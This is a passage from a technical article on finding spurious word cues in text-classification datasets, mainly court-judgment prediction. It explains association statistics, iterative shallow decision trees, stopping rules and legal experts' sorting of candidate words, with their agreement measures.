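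PMI("represented", violation) = log(0.170 / 0.425) ≈ −0.92

PMI("represented", non-violation) = log(0.680 / 0.425) ≈ 0.47.

The joint frequencies are 604 / 7,100 ≈ 0.085 and 2,413 / 7,100 ≈ 0.340, so

LMI("represented", violation) ≈ 0.085 × (−0.92) ≈ −0.078

LMI("represented", non-violation) ≈ 0.340 × 0.47 ≈ 0.160.

The absolute difference in LMI is about 0.238. A word that occurs in three cases, all non-violations, has a higher PMI (0.69), but its LMI difference is 0.0003, about 800 times smaller.

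The calculation also reveals a contradiction in the paper. According to the text, "represented" strongly correlates with the positive class, which is "violation" in task J, but the table links it to non-violation. The table must be right, since the word comes from the opening of inadmissible cases, and adding it to a violation case changed the predictions of trained models. The error would not have affected the filter, which uses the absolute difference and so gives the same result in either direction.

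Finally, T.Y.S.S and colleagues turn each LMI difference into a z-score by subtracting the average over the vocabulary and dividing by the standard deviation. They describe this as a way to identify significant words but give no cut-off. The z-score measures how far a word is from the vocabulary average, which doesn't establish that its link to the label is stronger than chance would produce. If the labels were shuffled at random, the LMI differences would shrink, but so would their standard deviation, and some words would still have large z-scores.

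### Testing against chance

Gardner and colleagues use a different z, which does measure the evidence against chance. Suppose a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences has the label. If the word had no link to the label, the expected share would be *p*₀, which is 1/2 with two balanced labels and 1/3 in SNLI. The test statistic is the gap between the two shares in standard errors:

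*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

For "represented", *p̂* is 2,413 / 3,017, or 0.80, and *z* is about 33.

If an auditor tests 28,000 words that have no link to the label, about 280 will pass by chance at a significance level of 0.01. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words. With 28,000 words, *z* must be roughly 5 or more. A word that occurs *n* times, always with the same one of two balanced labels, has a *z* of √*n*, so it must occur at least 25 times to pass. The test thus excludes very rare words without a separate frequency cut-off.

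The next table compares the measures on "represented" and four invented words, each in a dataset the size of task J's. The log-frequency LMI comes from Román Jaimes, who replaced the joint frequency in LMI with the logarithm of the joint count.

| Word | Cases with the word | Share non-violation | PMI | LMI difference | Log-frequency LMI | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "represented" | 3,017 | 80% | 0.47 | 0.238 | 3.66 | 32.9 |
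| Rare word | 3 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.0003 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Uncommon word | 40 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.0039 | 2.56 | 6.3 |
| Common word | 3,550 | 50.6% | 0.01 | 0.0059 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| Very common word | 6,000 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.32 | 3.1 |

Every measure except PMI ranks "represented" first, so the choice of filter would hardly affect the strongest cue in task J, but it does affect weaker ones. LMI ranks the common word, whose imbalance could easily be due to chance, above the uncommon word, which almost certainly has a real link to the label. This happens because, with balanced labels and a weak link, the LMI difference is approximately *z*√*n* / *N*, where *N* is the number of texts. For the same strength of evidence, a word that is a hundred times as common gets an LMI difference ten times as large.

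Languages such as Polish split a word into several forms, which also affects the measures differently. If "represented" had four equally common forms and no case contained two of them, each form would keep a PMI of 0.47, but its LMI difference would fall to a quarter, about 0.06, and its *z* to half, about 16.

Log-frequency LMI corrects much of the bias towards common words. Among SNLI bigrams, ordinary LMI ranked "in the" first as a sign of contradiction, although only 42% of its 33,127 occurrences had that label. "Nobody is", which always had that label, came sixth. The log-frequency version ranked "nobody is" first, and each of its top fifteen bigrams had the label at least 83% of the time. But it has no built-in baseline for chance, and in the table it ranks the rare word, whose association could plausibly be accidental, above the very common one. It works well for Román Jaimes, who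 needed only the top 20 bigrams from about 550,000 training pairs, but using it as a threshold with a few dozen court cases would be riskier.

The z-test relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable for small *n*. Gardner and colleagues also counted each repetition of a word in a text as a separate occurrence. This matters little in a one-sentence caption, but repetitions in a long judgment are not independent, and they inflate *z*. The expected share, *p*₀, also has to match the dataset. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied the test to about 5,000 statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible as common sense. Only about 22% were plausible, so they set *p*₀ to each label's overall share. With *p*₀ at one half, most common words would have looked like signs of implausibility. They ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences, and after a Bonferroni correction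 the test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

*z* grows with the dataset, while PMI and LMI do not, so a high *z* does not mean a strong link either. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their analysis on 24% of SNLI, far fewer words stood out. Text length can also produce a significant result by itself. The imaginary word has a *z* of about 9, even though it appears in 42% of violation cases and 30% of non-violation cases only because violation cases are longer.

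### Exact tests and replication

Ravuru and Srivastava use Fisher's exact test, which starts from a table of four counts, the numbers of texts with and without the feature under each label. The test keeps the totals fixed and calculates how often randomly assigned labels would produce a table at least as lopsided. Because the calculation is exact, it works for small counts. For the three-case word, it gives the same one-in-four probability as at the start of this section.

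Fisher's test also uses the cases where a word is absent, which the z-test leaves out. The very common word in the table has a *z* of only 3.1, below the Bonferroni threshold. But 61% of the 1,100 cases without the word are violations, so its absence is informative, and a tree can use absence as easily as presence. With these cases included, Fisher's test gives overwhelming evidence of a link.

To correct for running many tests, Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest and accepts all of them up to the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/*m*. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted features to 5%, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm. In their setup, the largest accepted probability was about 0.004. Their inference experiment had 172 patterns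 and three labels, so a Bonferroni cut-off at the same level would be about 0.0001. The looser rule suits an audit that ends with expert review, because an expert can discard a few accidental words but can't recover words the filter has removed.

Ravuru and Srivastava add two safeguards against trivial results. A feature must occur in at least five texts and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. This ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in texts with the label by the odds in the other texts, and is about 10 for "represented" and non-violation. The feature's link to the label must also hold in a separate 30% of the sample, which removes features that passed by chance. *Fool Me Twice* makes an informal version of this check by comparing training and development data. FEVER has many bigrams that strongly predict "refutes" in both, and the game-based dataset has none.

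The separate sample comes from the same source as the rest of the dataset and shares its biases, so replication shows that a pattern is stable but not whether it is spurious. Replication also requires enough data. Setting aside 30% of the 81 Article 9 cases would leave about 24 for confirmation, too few for most words to pass.

One experiment suggests that these checks improve a word list. Ravuru and Srivastava took words with high PMI from a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and used them to retrain a classifier, with and without the statistical checks. Over three runs, average accuracy on the group of comments that the classifier handled worst was 64.8% without the checks and 68.2% with them, while the standard deviation fell from 6.9 points to 0.9. The difference in accuracy is small compared with the spread of the unchecked runs, so the greater stability is the clearer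 benefit. The checks also removed redundant features, so we can't attribute the improvement to Fisher's test alone.

All of these filters can discard a word that matters only in combination with others. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's example of four two-word texts, where "not" reverses "good" and "bad", PMI, the LMI difference and *z* are zero for every word, and the odds ratio is 1. A tree of depth two could classify all four texts correctly, but only if the filter had kept the words. Ravuru and Srivastava partly avoid this problem because some of their patterns already combine two conditions, such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. A filter on single words mostly limits the tree to combining words that are each predictive on their own.

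## Training shallow trees and removing their words round by round

After filtering, the auditor has a table with a row for each text and a column for each remaining word. A decision tree splits the training texts into those that contain a certain word and those that don't, then splits each group by another word, and so on. When the splitting stops, each final group, or leaf, predicts the label that most of its training texts have.

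### Choosing the word for a split

The algorithm tries every word and keeps the one that leaves the two new groups least mixed. The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain it as the chance of mislabelling a random text from a group if one drew its label at random from the labels in that group. With two labels, one of which has the share *p*,

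*G* = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

*G* is 0 when all the texts have the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. A split is worth the difference between the impurity before it and the average impurity after it, with each new group weighted by its share of the texts. For "represented" in task J, the counts from the previous section give:

| Group | Cases | Violation | Non-violation | *G* |
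|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training cases | 7,100 | 3,551 | 3,549 | 0.500 |
| With "represented" | 3,017 | 604 | 2,413 | 0.320 |
| Without "represented" | 4,083 | 2,947 | 1,136 | 0.402 |

The weighted average impurity after the split is 0.425 × 0.320 + 0.575 × 0.402 ≈ 0.367, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.133. If the tree stopped after this question, it would predict "non-violation" for cases with "represented" and "violation" for the others, and it would be right in 2,413 + 2,947 = 5,360 training cases, or 75.5%.

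T.Y.S.S and colleagues don't say which measure their trees used. Some programs use entropy, which for "represented" falls from 1 bit to about 0.80. Coadou (2022) writes in *Boosted decision trees* that entropy and Gini impurity usually perform about equally well. Counting errors directly works less well, because some useful splits don't change the number of errors. Suppose 72 of 90 cases are violations, and a word divides them into a group of 60 with 54 violations and a group of 30 with 18. The tree still predicts "violation" for both groups, so the number of errors stays at 18, but *G* falls from 0.32 to 0.28. A tree that uses Gini impurity may therefore contain a word that changes none of its predictions.

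The algorithm is greedy. It picks the best word for the current group without checking which choice would lead to the best complete tree, and it never revises a split.

### Seven words at a time

The trees in the court study have a depth of three, so each text passes through at most three questions. A tree has one question at the root, up to two on the next level and up to four on the last, so it uses at most seven words and has at most eight leaves. It uses fewer words if the same word appears in two branches, or if a branch stops early because all its texts have the same label.

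Seven words are few enough for an expert to read, but a single tree misses most of the cues in a dataset. The audit therefore repeats the training:

```
vocabulary = words that passed the filter
candidates = empty list

repeat:
    tree  = train a depth-3 tree on the training texts, using vocabulary
    score = macro-F1 of tree on the development texts
    words = all words that appear in tree
    add words to candidates, with the round number and score
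    delete words from vocabulary
until the stopping rule applies

give candidates to the expert
```

A single tree misses cues because of masking, which Coadou describes as a problem for anyone trying to learn from a tree's structure. Suppose a word occurs in 95% of the cases containing "represented", whatever their outcome, and in no other case. At the root, it would lower the impurity by 0.122, almost as much as "represented" does. But after the tree splits on "represented", the other word is useless because it never occurs in one branch and is equally common in violation and non-violation cases in the other. The tree doesn't split on it at any later level, yet it becomes the best available word as soon as the auditor deletes "represented".

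This probably happened in task J, where the expert rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph" as spurious. Five of these words would fit into the kind of opening sentence that inadmissible cases share, such as a statement that Mr X is a Polish national represented by a lawyer practising in Warsaw. "Agent" and "summarised" could come from similar formulas about the government's representative and the facts of the case, while "paragraph" is harder to explain. Words from the same sentence mask one another, so a single tree would be unlikely to use many of them.

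A larger tree would not solve the problem. A tree of depth six can hold 63 words, as many as nine trees of depth three, but 32 of those words are on the bottom level, where the 7,100 training cases have been divided into groups averaging 222. In the small trees, even the words on the bottom level split groups averaging 1,775 cases. T.Y.S.S and colleagues chose repeated small trees because the words that reduce entropy most are usually near the root.

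One alternative to retraining is to look for surrogate splits. For each split in a tree, the algorithm finds the other word that divides the texts most similarly. The imagined word would agree with "represented" in about 98% of the training cases. But a surrogate stands in for a word already in the tree, so this method would not find an unrelated cue.

Masking doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict well. *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (2017) distinguishes finding a smallest set of features that holds all the available information about the label from finding every relevant feature. Standard training does something like finding a smallest set, but an audit needs every relevant feature, because a neural model trained on the same texts can use any word in the opening sentence.

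In *Iterative feature removal yields highly discriminative pathways*, O'Hara, Wang and colleagues (2013) used the same loop on gene activity, training a classifier to tell whether people exposed to influenza had fallen ill. In each round the classifier used about 30 of 12,023 genes, which the researchers deleted before the next round. About 40 successive sets, totalling some 1,200 genes, predicted illness roughly equally well. In lung tumour data, genes for phosphorus metabolism appeared in 10 of the first 30 rounds but in none of the first six, so a search for one small set would have missed them.

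### A series of trees for each task

In task J, T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained one series of trees to distinguish violation from non-violation cases. In the other tasks, they trained a separate series for each of the ten articles.

For tasks A and B, they used a one-vs-rest set-up, in which cases labelled with a given article are positive and all others are negative. For task A given B, they used only cases in which the applicant had alleged the article, and separated those where the court agreed from those where it did not. A word that only identifies the topic helps little here, because every case in the comparison has the same topic.

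The four tasks therefore require 31 series of trees. Ten rounds per series would produce up to 2,170 words, though many would be duplicates. The published lists of spurious words contain duplicates ("hearing" appears three times in the list for task A), presumably because they combine the results for different articles.

The groups are also very different in size. In task B, a tree that never predicts Article 9 is right 99.1% of the time. A word could be a strong cue, raising the share of Article 9 cases in a leaf from 0.9% to 40%, without changing the leaf's prediction of "not alleged". One solution is to weight the cases so that both labels have the same total weight at the root.

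### Scores by round

T.Y.S.S and colleagues report that the first trees could come close to the BERT models in macro-F1. In task J, the question about "represented" alone would give a macro-F1 of about 75 on the training cases, compared with the neural baseline's 81.2 on the test set. The comparison is rough because the word may be a weaker cue in the later test cases, where the linear classifier of Chalkidis and colleagues scored only 71.8.

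Removing the words had different effects in the four tasks:

- In task J, macro-F1 fell steeply after the fifth round, by which time the auditors had removed at most 35 words.
- In task B, it barely fell, even after several rounds.
- In task A, it also declined less sharply than in task J.
- In task A given B, it was low from the start and even rose slightly. The scores differed widely between articles.

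Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007), in *Measuring Differentiability*, used curves of this kind to identify authors. They trained a linear classifier to tell sections of one book from sections of an author's other books, using the 250 most frequent words. After each round, they removed the three words that most strongly indicated each side. At first, the classifier could distinguish Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from the work of Melville, Cooper and Hawthorne himself with more than 98% accuracy. A few words, including "he" and "she", accounted for most of the difference from Hawthorne's other book. After these words were removed, accuracy fell suddenly for Hawthorne but slowly for the other two authors.

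In all 20 comparisons of a book with its own author's work, Koppel and colleagues found that accuracy was below 89% after six rounds and that the second-largest drop over two rounds was more than 16 points. Only 5 of 189 comparisons with a different author met both conditions. These cut-offs depend on the setting. When the researchers started with 1,000 words instead of 250, their full method recognised only 11 of the 20 same-author pairs, down from 19, because more distinguishing words remained after each round. An auditor comparing the curves of two datasets should therefore start with vocabularies of similar size.

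By this reasoning, the steep fall in task J means that the trees relied on a small set of words, without which they could hardly tell violation and non-violation cases apart. This fits the formulaic-opening explanation. If each tree contained one or two words from the formula, five rounds would remove most or all of the eight listed words. But the curve alone doesn't show that the words are spurious, because a few legally decisive words would produce the same fall.

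T.Y.S.S and colleagues attribute the slow decline in task B to redundant vocabulary. Texts about police misconduct or court proceedings contain many words that identify the topic, so when the auditor removes some, the trees use others. Most of these words are probably legitimate cues, since the task amounts to topic classification. But a spurious word can be hidden among them, and the trees may not select it for many rounds. The authors consider this a limitation of their method, which works best when a few words stand out.

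### When to stop

T.Y.S.S and colleagues don't give a stopping rule, but their curves suggest several. All of them require scores on texts the trees were not trained on. In the influenza study, the classifier fitted its training samples perfectly for about 200 rounds, long after its accuracy on new samples had declined.

If the score falls steeply, as in task J, the auditor can stop once it matches that of a tree trained on randomly shuffled labels. One bad round is not enough, because scores vary by chance. O'Hara and colleagues advise against a hard threshold and follow a rolling average instead. Accuracy can also mislead. Late in their lung cancer experiment, it suddenly rose because the classifier was assigning nearly every sample to one class, which made up 89% of the test data. In task J, always predicting "violation" would give 66% accuracy on the test cases but a macro-F1 of only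 about 40.

If the score hardly falls, as in task B, the auditor would have to delete most of the relevant vocabulary before it reached chance. Instead, the expert can review the words after each round, and the auditor can stop after several rounds in a row with no new spurious words. This rule may miss a spurious word that would have appeared later, so the audit report should give the number of rounds and the final score.

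If the score starts close to chance, the words may not be worth showing to an expert. Task A given B comes closest to this case. Removing useful words should normally make a tree worse, so a rise in the score suggests that some of the removed words had matched the training labels by luck. The rise could also be noise, given such large differences between articles. The auditor should compare each article with its own shuffled-label baseline and leave out those that don't beat it.

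A stricter rule comes from research on pain. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* describes removing the selected features and then testing whether any of several kinds of classifier can still learn from the rest. This check makes sense when most features are irrelevant. But in text classification, at least in tasks like B, the remaining words should still predict the label, so the rule would rarely be met.

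### Ranked lists, linear models and boosted trees

An auditor could skip the trees and rank all words by the strength of their link to the label. With two labels, the top word in a list ranked by chi-squared is always the word at the root of the tree. This is because a split on the presence of a word lowers Gini impurity by 2*p*(1 − *p*)φ², where *p* is the share of texts with one of the labels and φ is the correlation between the word and the label, and φ² is the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of texts. For "represented", φ is 0.516 in absolute value, and 0.5 × 0.516² gives the same 0.133 as before.

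A ranked list has no masking, so the imagined word that accompanies "represented" would appear near the top at once, without any retraining. For task J, such a list would probably have revealed the formulaic opening as well as the loop did. But the list can be very long. Gardner and colleagues used their z-statistic to find far more biased words in SNLI than a PMI analysis would suggest, whereas a depth-three tree adds at most seven words per round.

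A tree's main advantage is that it can find words that matter only in certain texts. After the split on "represented", the tree searches separately among the 4,083 cases without the word, most of which are admissible. A word that distinguishes violations from non-violations within this group might rank low in a list for the whole dataset.

O'Hara and colleagues give an example of what single-feature rankings can miss. A classifier using 17 genes from two biological groups labelled all 57 influenza test samples correctly, while one using the 17 top-ranked genes got 89.5% right. Only five of the first classifier's genes ranked in the top 500. However, the researchers chose its two groups by testing 66 pairs on the same samples and picking the best, so the perfect score is partly due to selection. In a later analysis that chose the groups by cross-validation, paired groups clearly beat the ordinary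 selection method on only one of four datasets.

The influenza study used a sparse linear model in its loop. This kind of model adds up a weight for each feature, and a penalty sets most of the weights to zero. It estimates every weight from all the texts, so it doesn't run out of data as quickly as a tree, and the expert can see from a weight's sign which label the word supports. But like a tree, it drops redundant words, so it needs the same loop. It also can't represent a rule such as "this word matters only if that one is absent" unless the auditor supplies the combination as a feature.

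Boosted trees are many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They usually predict better than one tree. In *Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction*, Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu (2021) found that XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees, performed comparably to Longformer, a neural model for long texts. They concluded that Longformer's improvement came from spurious correlations and that XGBoost was not subject to this problem. That can't be true of tree models in general, because a tree picks whichever word best separates the labels, and in task J this favours "represented". This is useful in an audit, where the tree is meant to expose such words. Boosting exposes them less clearly, since the auditor must summarise hundreds of trees with an importance score for each word.

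A single shallow tree is therefore a reasonable choice when the auditor suspects a few strong cues and wants short lists. Running a chi-squared ranking as well is sensible, since it takes almost no compute and immediately shows masked words.

### Shortcuts that need more than one word

Trees can combine words, but greedy training often misses the right combination. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's four two-word texts, where "not" reverses the meaning of "good" and "bad", no first split lowers the impurity, so an algorithm that requires an improvement stops immediately. In a real dataset, some other word would almost certainly correlate weakly with the label, and the tree would split on that word first.

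Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, looked for more complex patterns. They used an algorithm that learned a grammar from a dataset's unlabelled texts and divided each text into nested phrases. They then ranked the phrases by how much information they gave about the label. For sentence pairs, the grammar also matched words across the two sentences, so it could capture changes such as "man" becoming "woman" or the addition of "tall".

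In SNLI, the hypothesis replaced the premise's subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman" or "dog" with "cat", in 1,235 of the training pairs studied, and 91% of these were contradictions. Of the 1,945 pairs in which the hypothesis added an adjective, 72% were labeled "neutral". No single word captures either cue, since "woman" on its own barely helps predict whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A tree could in principle test whether "man" is in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 400 million such word pairs.

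BERT's errors followed these patterns. When the verbs were opposites, as with "standing" and "sitting", it got 99.4% of the contradictions right but only 55.6% of the pairs with other labels. The second figure is imprecise because, at the rate in the training data, only about 13 of the 16,000 validation pairs would be of that kind. In a more convincing test, Friedman and colleagues created new examples by adding adjectives with opposite meanings to different things, for instance by giving two black dogs a white ball, which doesn't create a contradiction. BERT predicted a contradiction for at least one pair in 71% of the 281 sets of edited pairs.

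They also compared these patterns with simpler versions. A pattern that only requires "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis also matches a pair in which a man feeds ducks and then feeds a human. The simpler patterns matched more examples but predicted the labels less well and were less closely related to BERT's errors. An audit based on single words can therefore find signs of a shortcut but underestimate its strength.

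Grammar can also group different forms of the same cue. In film reviews, one grammatical category covered ratings such as "4/10", "3 out of 10" and "my grade: d". A tree trained on text split at spaces may find "4/10", but it would treat the parts of the other ratings as unrelated words.

The method is hard to apply to court cases. For sentence pairs, the computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths makes the analysis 64 times slower. Friedman and colleagues left out about 20% of SNLI and 30% of a dataset of question pairs because the sentences were too long. Single texts take less computing time, and they handled long film reviews by analysing each sentence separately. One could do the same with the facts of a case, but formulaic wording that spans several sentences would then appear as separate patterns.

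### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant vocabulary | The score barely falls, and each round brings new words on the same topic | Compare only texts on the same topic, or have the expert review each round |
| Unstable splits | Small changes in the training texts produce different words | Repeat the loop on resampled texts and count how often each word appears |
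| Sparse words | A word separates the training texts well but fails on new ones | Require a minimum number of texts in each leaf |
| Cues that are not words | The list contains many ordinary words, or a larger model still does well after the trees fail | Add length, numbering and metadata as features |

Trees are known to be unstable. When Bertsimas and Digalakis trained a tree on half of the training records from a study of sarcoma patients and then on all of them, its depth fell from four to two and the number of features from five to two. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that a change near the root can alter everything below it, because each split determines which texts reach the next one. Very shallow trees can be an exception, but *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) notes that a tree with a single question may choose the same split every time the data changes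 and still be inaccurate.

The loop reduces this problem when the cues are strong. If two words are nearly equal, a small change in the data may decide which comes first, but the other will probably appear in the next round. The combined list should therefore vary less than any single tree. Weaker words may still come and go. To see which ones do, the auditor can draw new training sets of the same size at random, with repetition allowed, and run the whole loop on each. Bertsimas and Digalakis used such samples to select a tree that resembled many others. In six medical datasets, the most stable trees were on average 38% closer to the comparison trees than the most accurate ones were, but their AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.04 lower. An auditor can keep the words that recur across runs instead of picking one best tree.

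In small groups of texts, even words that are not rare can seem predictive by chance. In task A given B, Article 9 has 81 training cases, so the last level of the tree splits groups of around 20. Suppose such a group has ten violations and ten non-violations, and a word unrelated to the outcome occurs in half of the texts. The word has about a 1 in 43 chance of occurring in at least eight of the cases with one outcome and at most two of those with the other. About 23 of every 1,000 such words would do so, and each would lower the impurity of its group by at least 0.18, more than "represented" does at the root in task J. A minimum leaf size helps, but it has to suit the data. With a minimum of 50 cases per leaf, the tree for Article 9 couldn't split at all, and with a minimum of ten it could have eight leaves only if they were almost equal in size.

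Finally, the vocabulary may not contain the cue. For example, a tree may pick up text length through unrelated common words that long texts are more likely to contain. The spurious words in task A include "could", "also", "one" and "within", which would fit this explanation, although other explanations are possible. Paragraph numbers can be in the vocabulary, because a program that splits text at spaces would treat "2." as a word. The absence of "2." would suggest an admissible case. T.Y.S.S and colleagues removed the numbers beforehand and dealt with length and respondent state separately. One could also add all three to the table, since a tree can use numbers and categories alongside words. In task J, the tree might then split on whether the first paragraph number is below three, and the expert would see the cue directly.

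## How experts sort the candidate words

The trees find words that predict the label, but a person has to decide which of them ought to predict it. In the court study, Oana Ichim, a specialist in the European Court of Human Rights and one of the paper's four authors, sorted the candidate words into spurious and legally genuine. T.Y.S.S and colleagues point out that sorting words takes much less of an expert's time than annotating cases or writing altered versions of them by hand.

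### The lawyer's criterion

Ichim used the daily vocabulary of a human rights lawyer at the court as her reference. She counted a word as legally relevant if a lawyer could use it, on its own, in legal reasoning. This test works well for the words from task J, since nobody would argue that a state violated someone's rights because the applicant's lawyer practised in Warsaw.

"Religious" is a less obvious case, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues explain why Ichim rejected it. On its own, the word gives a lawyer no information about the content of a legal rule. In an argument about religious freedom, the legally relevant word is "freedom". Article 9 does mention religion, but restrictions related to religion can also come up under Articles 2, 3, 5 and 8. To decide whether a state has violated Article 9, the court relies on criteria such as tolerance and pluralism.

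The rejected word "religious" comes from task A given B, where the classifier is given the articles the applicant alleged. Rejecting it there is reasonable, because a dispute being about religion doesn't show who should win. The point about other articles is less convincing, because it would also count against "freedom", which is just as much a part of Article 10 (expression) and Article 11 (assembly). In task B, where the classifier must predict which articles the applicant alleged, "religious" would be a good and legitimate sign of Article 9. Ichim's criterion doesn't refer to the label, so it gives the same result in both tasks.

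These are the words she rejected in the three LexGLUE tasks, without repeats:

| Task | Words judged spurious |
|---|---|
| B | hearing, born, adjourned, detained, noted, alleged, investigation, place, question, members |
| A | stated, could, also, one, arrested, detained, hearing, investigation, within, due, second, certain |
| A given B | february, published, november, march, religious, investigation, first, service, letter, carried, would, one, submitted, head, damage, group, provided, seen |

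With the eight words from task J, this makes 43 different words. T.Y.S.S and colleagues print only the rejected words, so a reader can't tell what share of the candidates Ichim rejected or check whether she accepted any spurious ones. Some of the verdicts are also hard to interpret without the accepted words. For example, how to interpret her rejection of "detained" depends on whether she rejected or accepted "custody".

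The lists also don't show which article a tree used each word for. "Hearing" may well be irrelevant to a complaint about property, but Article 6 guarantees a fair and public hearing.

### Hard cases

The word "february" is spurious because judges don't decide cases by the month, though dates can matter. The same four researchers and two colleagues later had lawyers mark the relevant parts of court cases, using guidelines published in *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023). Under these guidelines, the lawyers mark a date if it reveals something about the substance of the complaint, such as when an arrest may last only 24 hours or three days. The time between two dates matters in such a case, and a single word can't express it.

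"Detained" and "arrested" are harder to sort. Article 5 protects liberty and limits the grounds on which a state may arrest or detain someone. Applicants alleged a violation of it in 18% of the LexGLUE training cases. If we changed "detained" to "questioned" in the facts of such a case, the complaint might no longer fall under Article 5, so "detained" would usually pass the causal test.

The rejected words "detained" and "arrested" are on the lists for tasks A and B, where the classifier has to recognise which right is at stake, but not on the list for task A given B. Rejecting them would make sense in task A given B, because almost every Article 5 case involves detention, lawful or not, so the words don't help to decide who wins. The trees may have used them for articles where they are irrelevant, but nobody can check this without the article names.

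Similar doubts apply to other words. Article 8 protects correspondence, so a "letter" that prison staff opened may be the whole subject of a complaint. "Investigation" is on all three lists, yet the later guidelines include the number of times authorities delayed an investigation among the facts that can matter under Articles 2 and 3.

Most of these problems come from judging words individually. The later guidelines focus instead on how the facts fit together to justify an outcome. Ichim noticed that combinations of words matter when she inspected the models in the 2022 study. The model trained to ignore the spurious signals highlighted words that together indicated the outcome, even when they were far apart in the text.

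When experts reject a word by this criterion, they are therefore judging only that the word alone doesn't justify a prediction. A classifier may still need the word, just as it needs "not" in an inference pair. Testing whether a model over-relies on "investigation" carries little risk, but training the model to disregard the word could remove information that a judge would use.

### How far legal experts agree

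T.Y.S.S and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might divide the words differently, but they didn't ask a second lawyer to sort the list. The same expert also marked the relevant paragraphs in the 50 cases used to evaluate their task J models. If her view of relevance were unusual, it would affect both the word list and the evaluation. For the other three tasks, they used paragraphs marked for *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*.

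Xu and colleagues created a dataset called RaVE, which gives better evidence on how far lawyers agree about passages. Two lawyers marked rationales, the parts of a text that an expert considers to support the outcome. Ichim had worked at the court as a case lawyer, and Isabella Risini was a visiting professor of law who had been a trainee there. They read the facts of 40 cases from 2019 to 2022. For each article that an applicant alleged had been violated, they predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

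The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of words on which the experts made the same decision, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each expert had marked as many words as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

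The mean kappa over the 76 pairs was 0.24. The average case in RaVE has 2,764 words, of which Ichim marked 485 (17.5%) and Risini 373 (13.5%). If both had marked words at random, they would have agreed on about 74% of the text, mainly because each left most of it unmarked. A kappa of 0.24 then corresponds to agreement on about 80%. They would have about 153 marked words in common, compared with 65 by chance, so Ichim would have marked about two fifths of the words that Risini marked. (This is a rough illustration, since Xu and colleagues treated very common words such as "the" as unmarked.)

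Agreement varied widely, from −0.03 to 0.56. It was negative for three pairs and above 0.4 for only 13. To find out why, Xu and colleagues listed possible sources of disagreement, including ambiguity in the law, confusing accounts of the facts, missing information about the complaint and personal judgment. They then looked for measurable signs of each:

| Feature of the case or complaint | Mean kappa with it | Mean kappa without it |
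|---|---|---|
| Complaint missing from the court's database entry | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Complaint under Article 6 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Judges' vote not unanimous | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Court named it a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Most of the missing complaints were secondary. The experts said they needed to know whether a complaint was the main one and which of the many parts of Article 6 it concerned. Agreement also fell as the number of paragraphs rose (correlation −0.27). The result for split votes is surprising, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become more settled since those judgments. Only the results for missing complaints and split votes would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. Pairs from the same case also aren't fully independent.

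Xu and colleagues also report that the experts agreed more about the relevant words when they predicted different outcomes. However, they define the variable for this comparison as 1 when the predictions are the same, so it is unclear whether agreement was higher when the predictions differed or when they matched.

### Judging fragments, with experts and language models

Namazov and colleagues instead asked whether the text behind a classifier's prediction would persuade a lawyer. They used two programs, MaRC and ISR, to extract the fragments that most influenced a classifier in ten cases where the court had found a violation. A lawyer, Expert A, separately chose passages from the same cases. Expert B then read only the extracted text and judged whether it supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to establish one.

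The fragments from ISR failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC in seven. Many were barely readable, such as "stated that, based" or a stray date. Expert A had mostly chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous passages, which Expert B found far more informative. The extraction programs may have caused some of the problem, since they often cut sentences in half, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from the classifier's reasoning.

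In an earlier training round, which was closer to a word review, legal experts judged 329 fragments one at a time and found that only 21 supported the outcome. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two reviewers), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Namazov and colleagues nevertheless dropped this step from the main study because the experts could learn very little about the outcome from a single fragment, whereas a set of fragments could be informative. The fragments averaged between 12 and 18 tokens (words or parts of words), so a single word would probably be even less informative.

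Both studies are about passages, and neither gives an agreement figure for a list of words. RaVE may understate how well lawyers would agree on a list, because kappa falls when one lawyer marks a whole sentence and the other marks only its key phrase, even if they agree about what matters. But a list lacks the context of a passage, so the lawyers might disagree about words with several possible uses, such as "letter".

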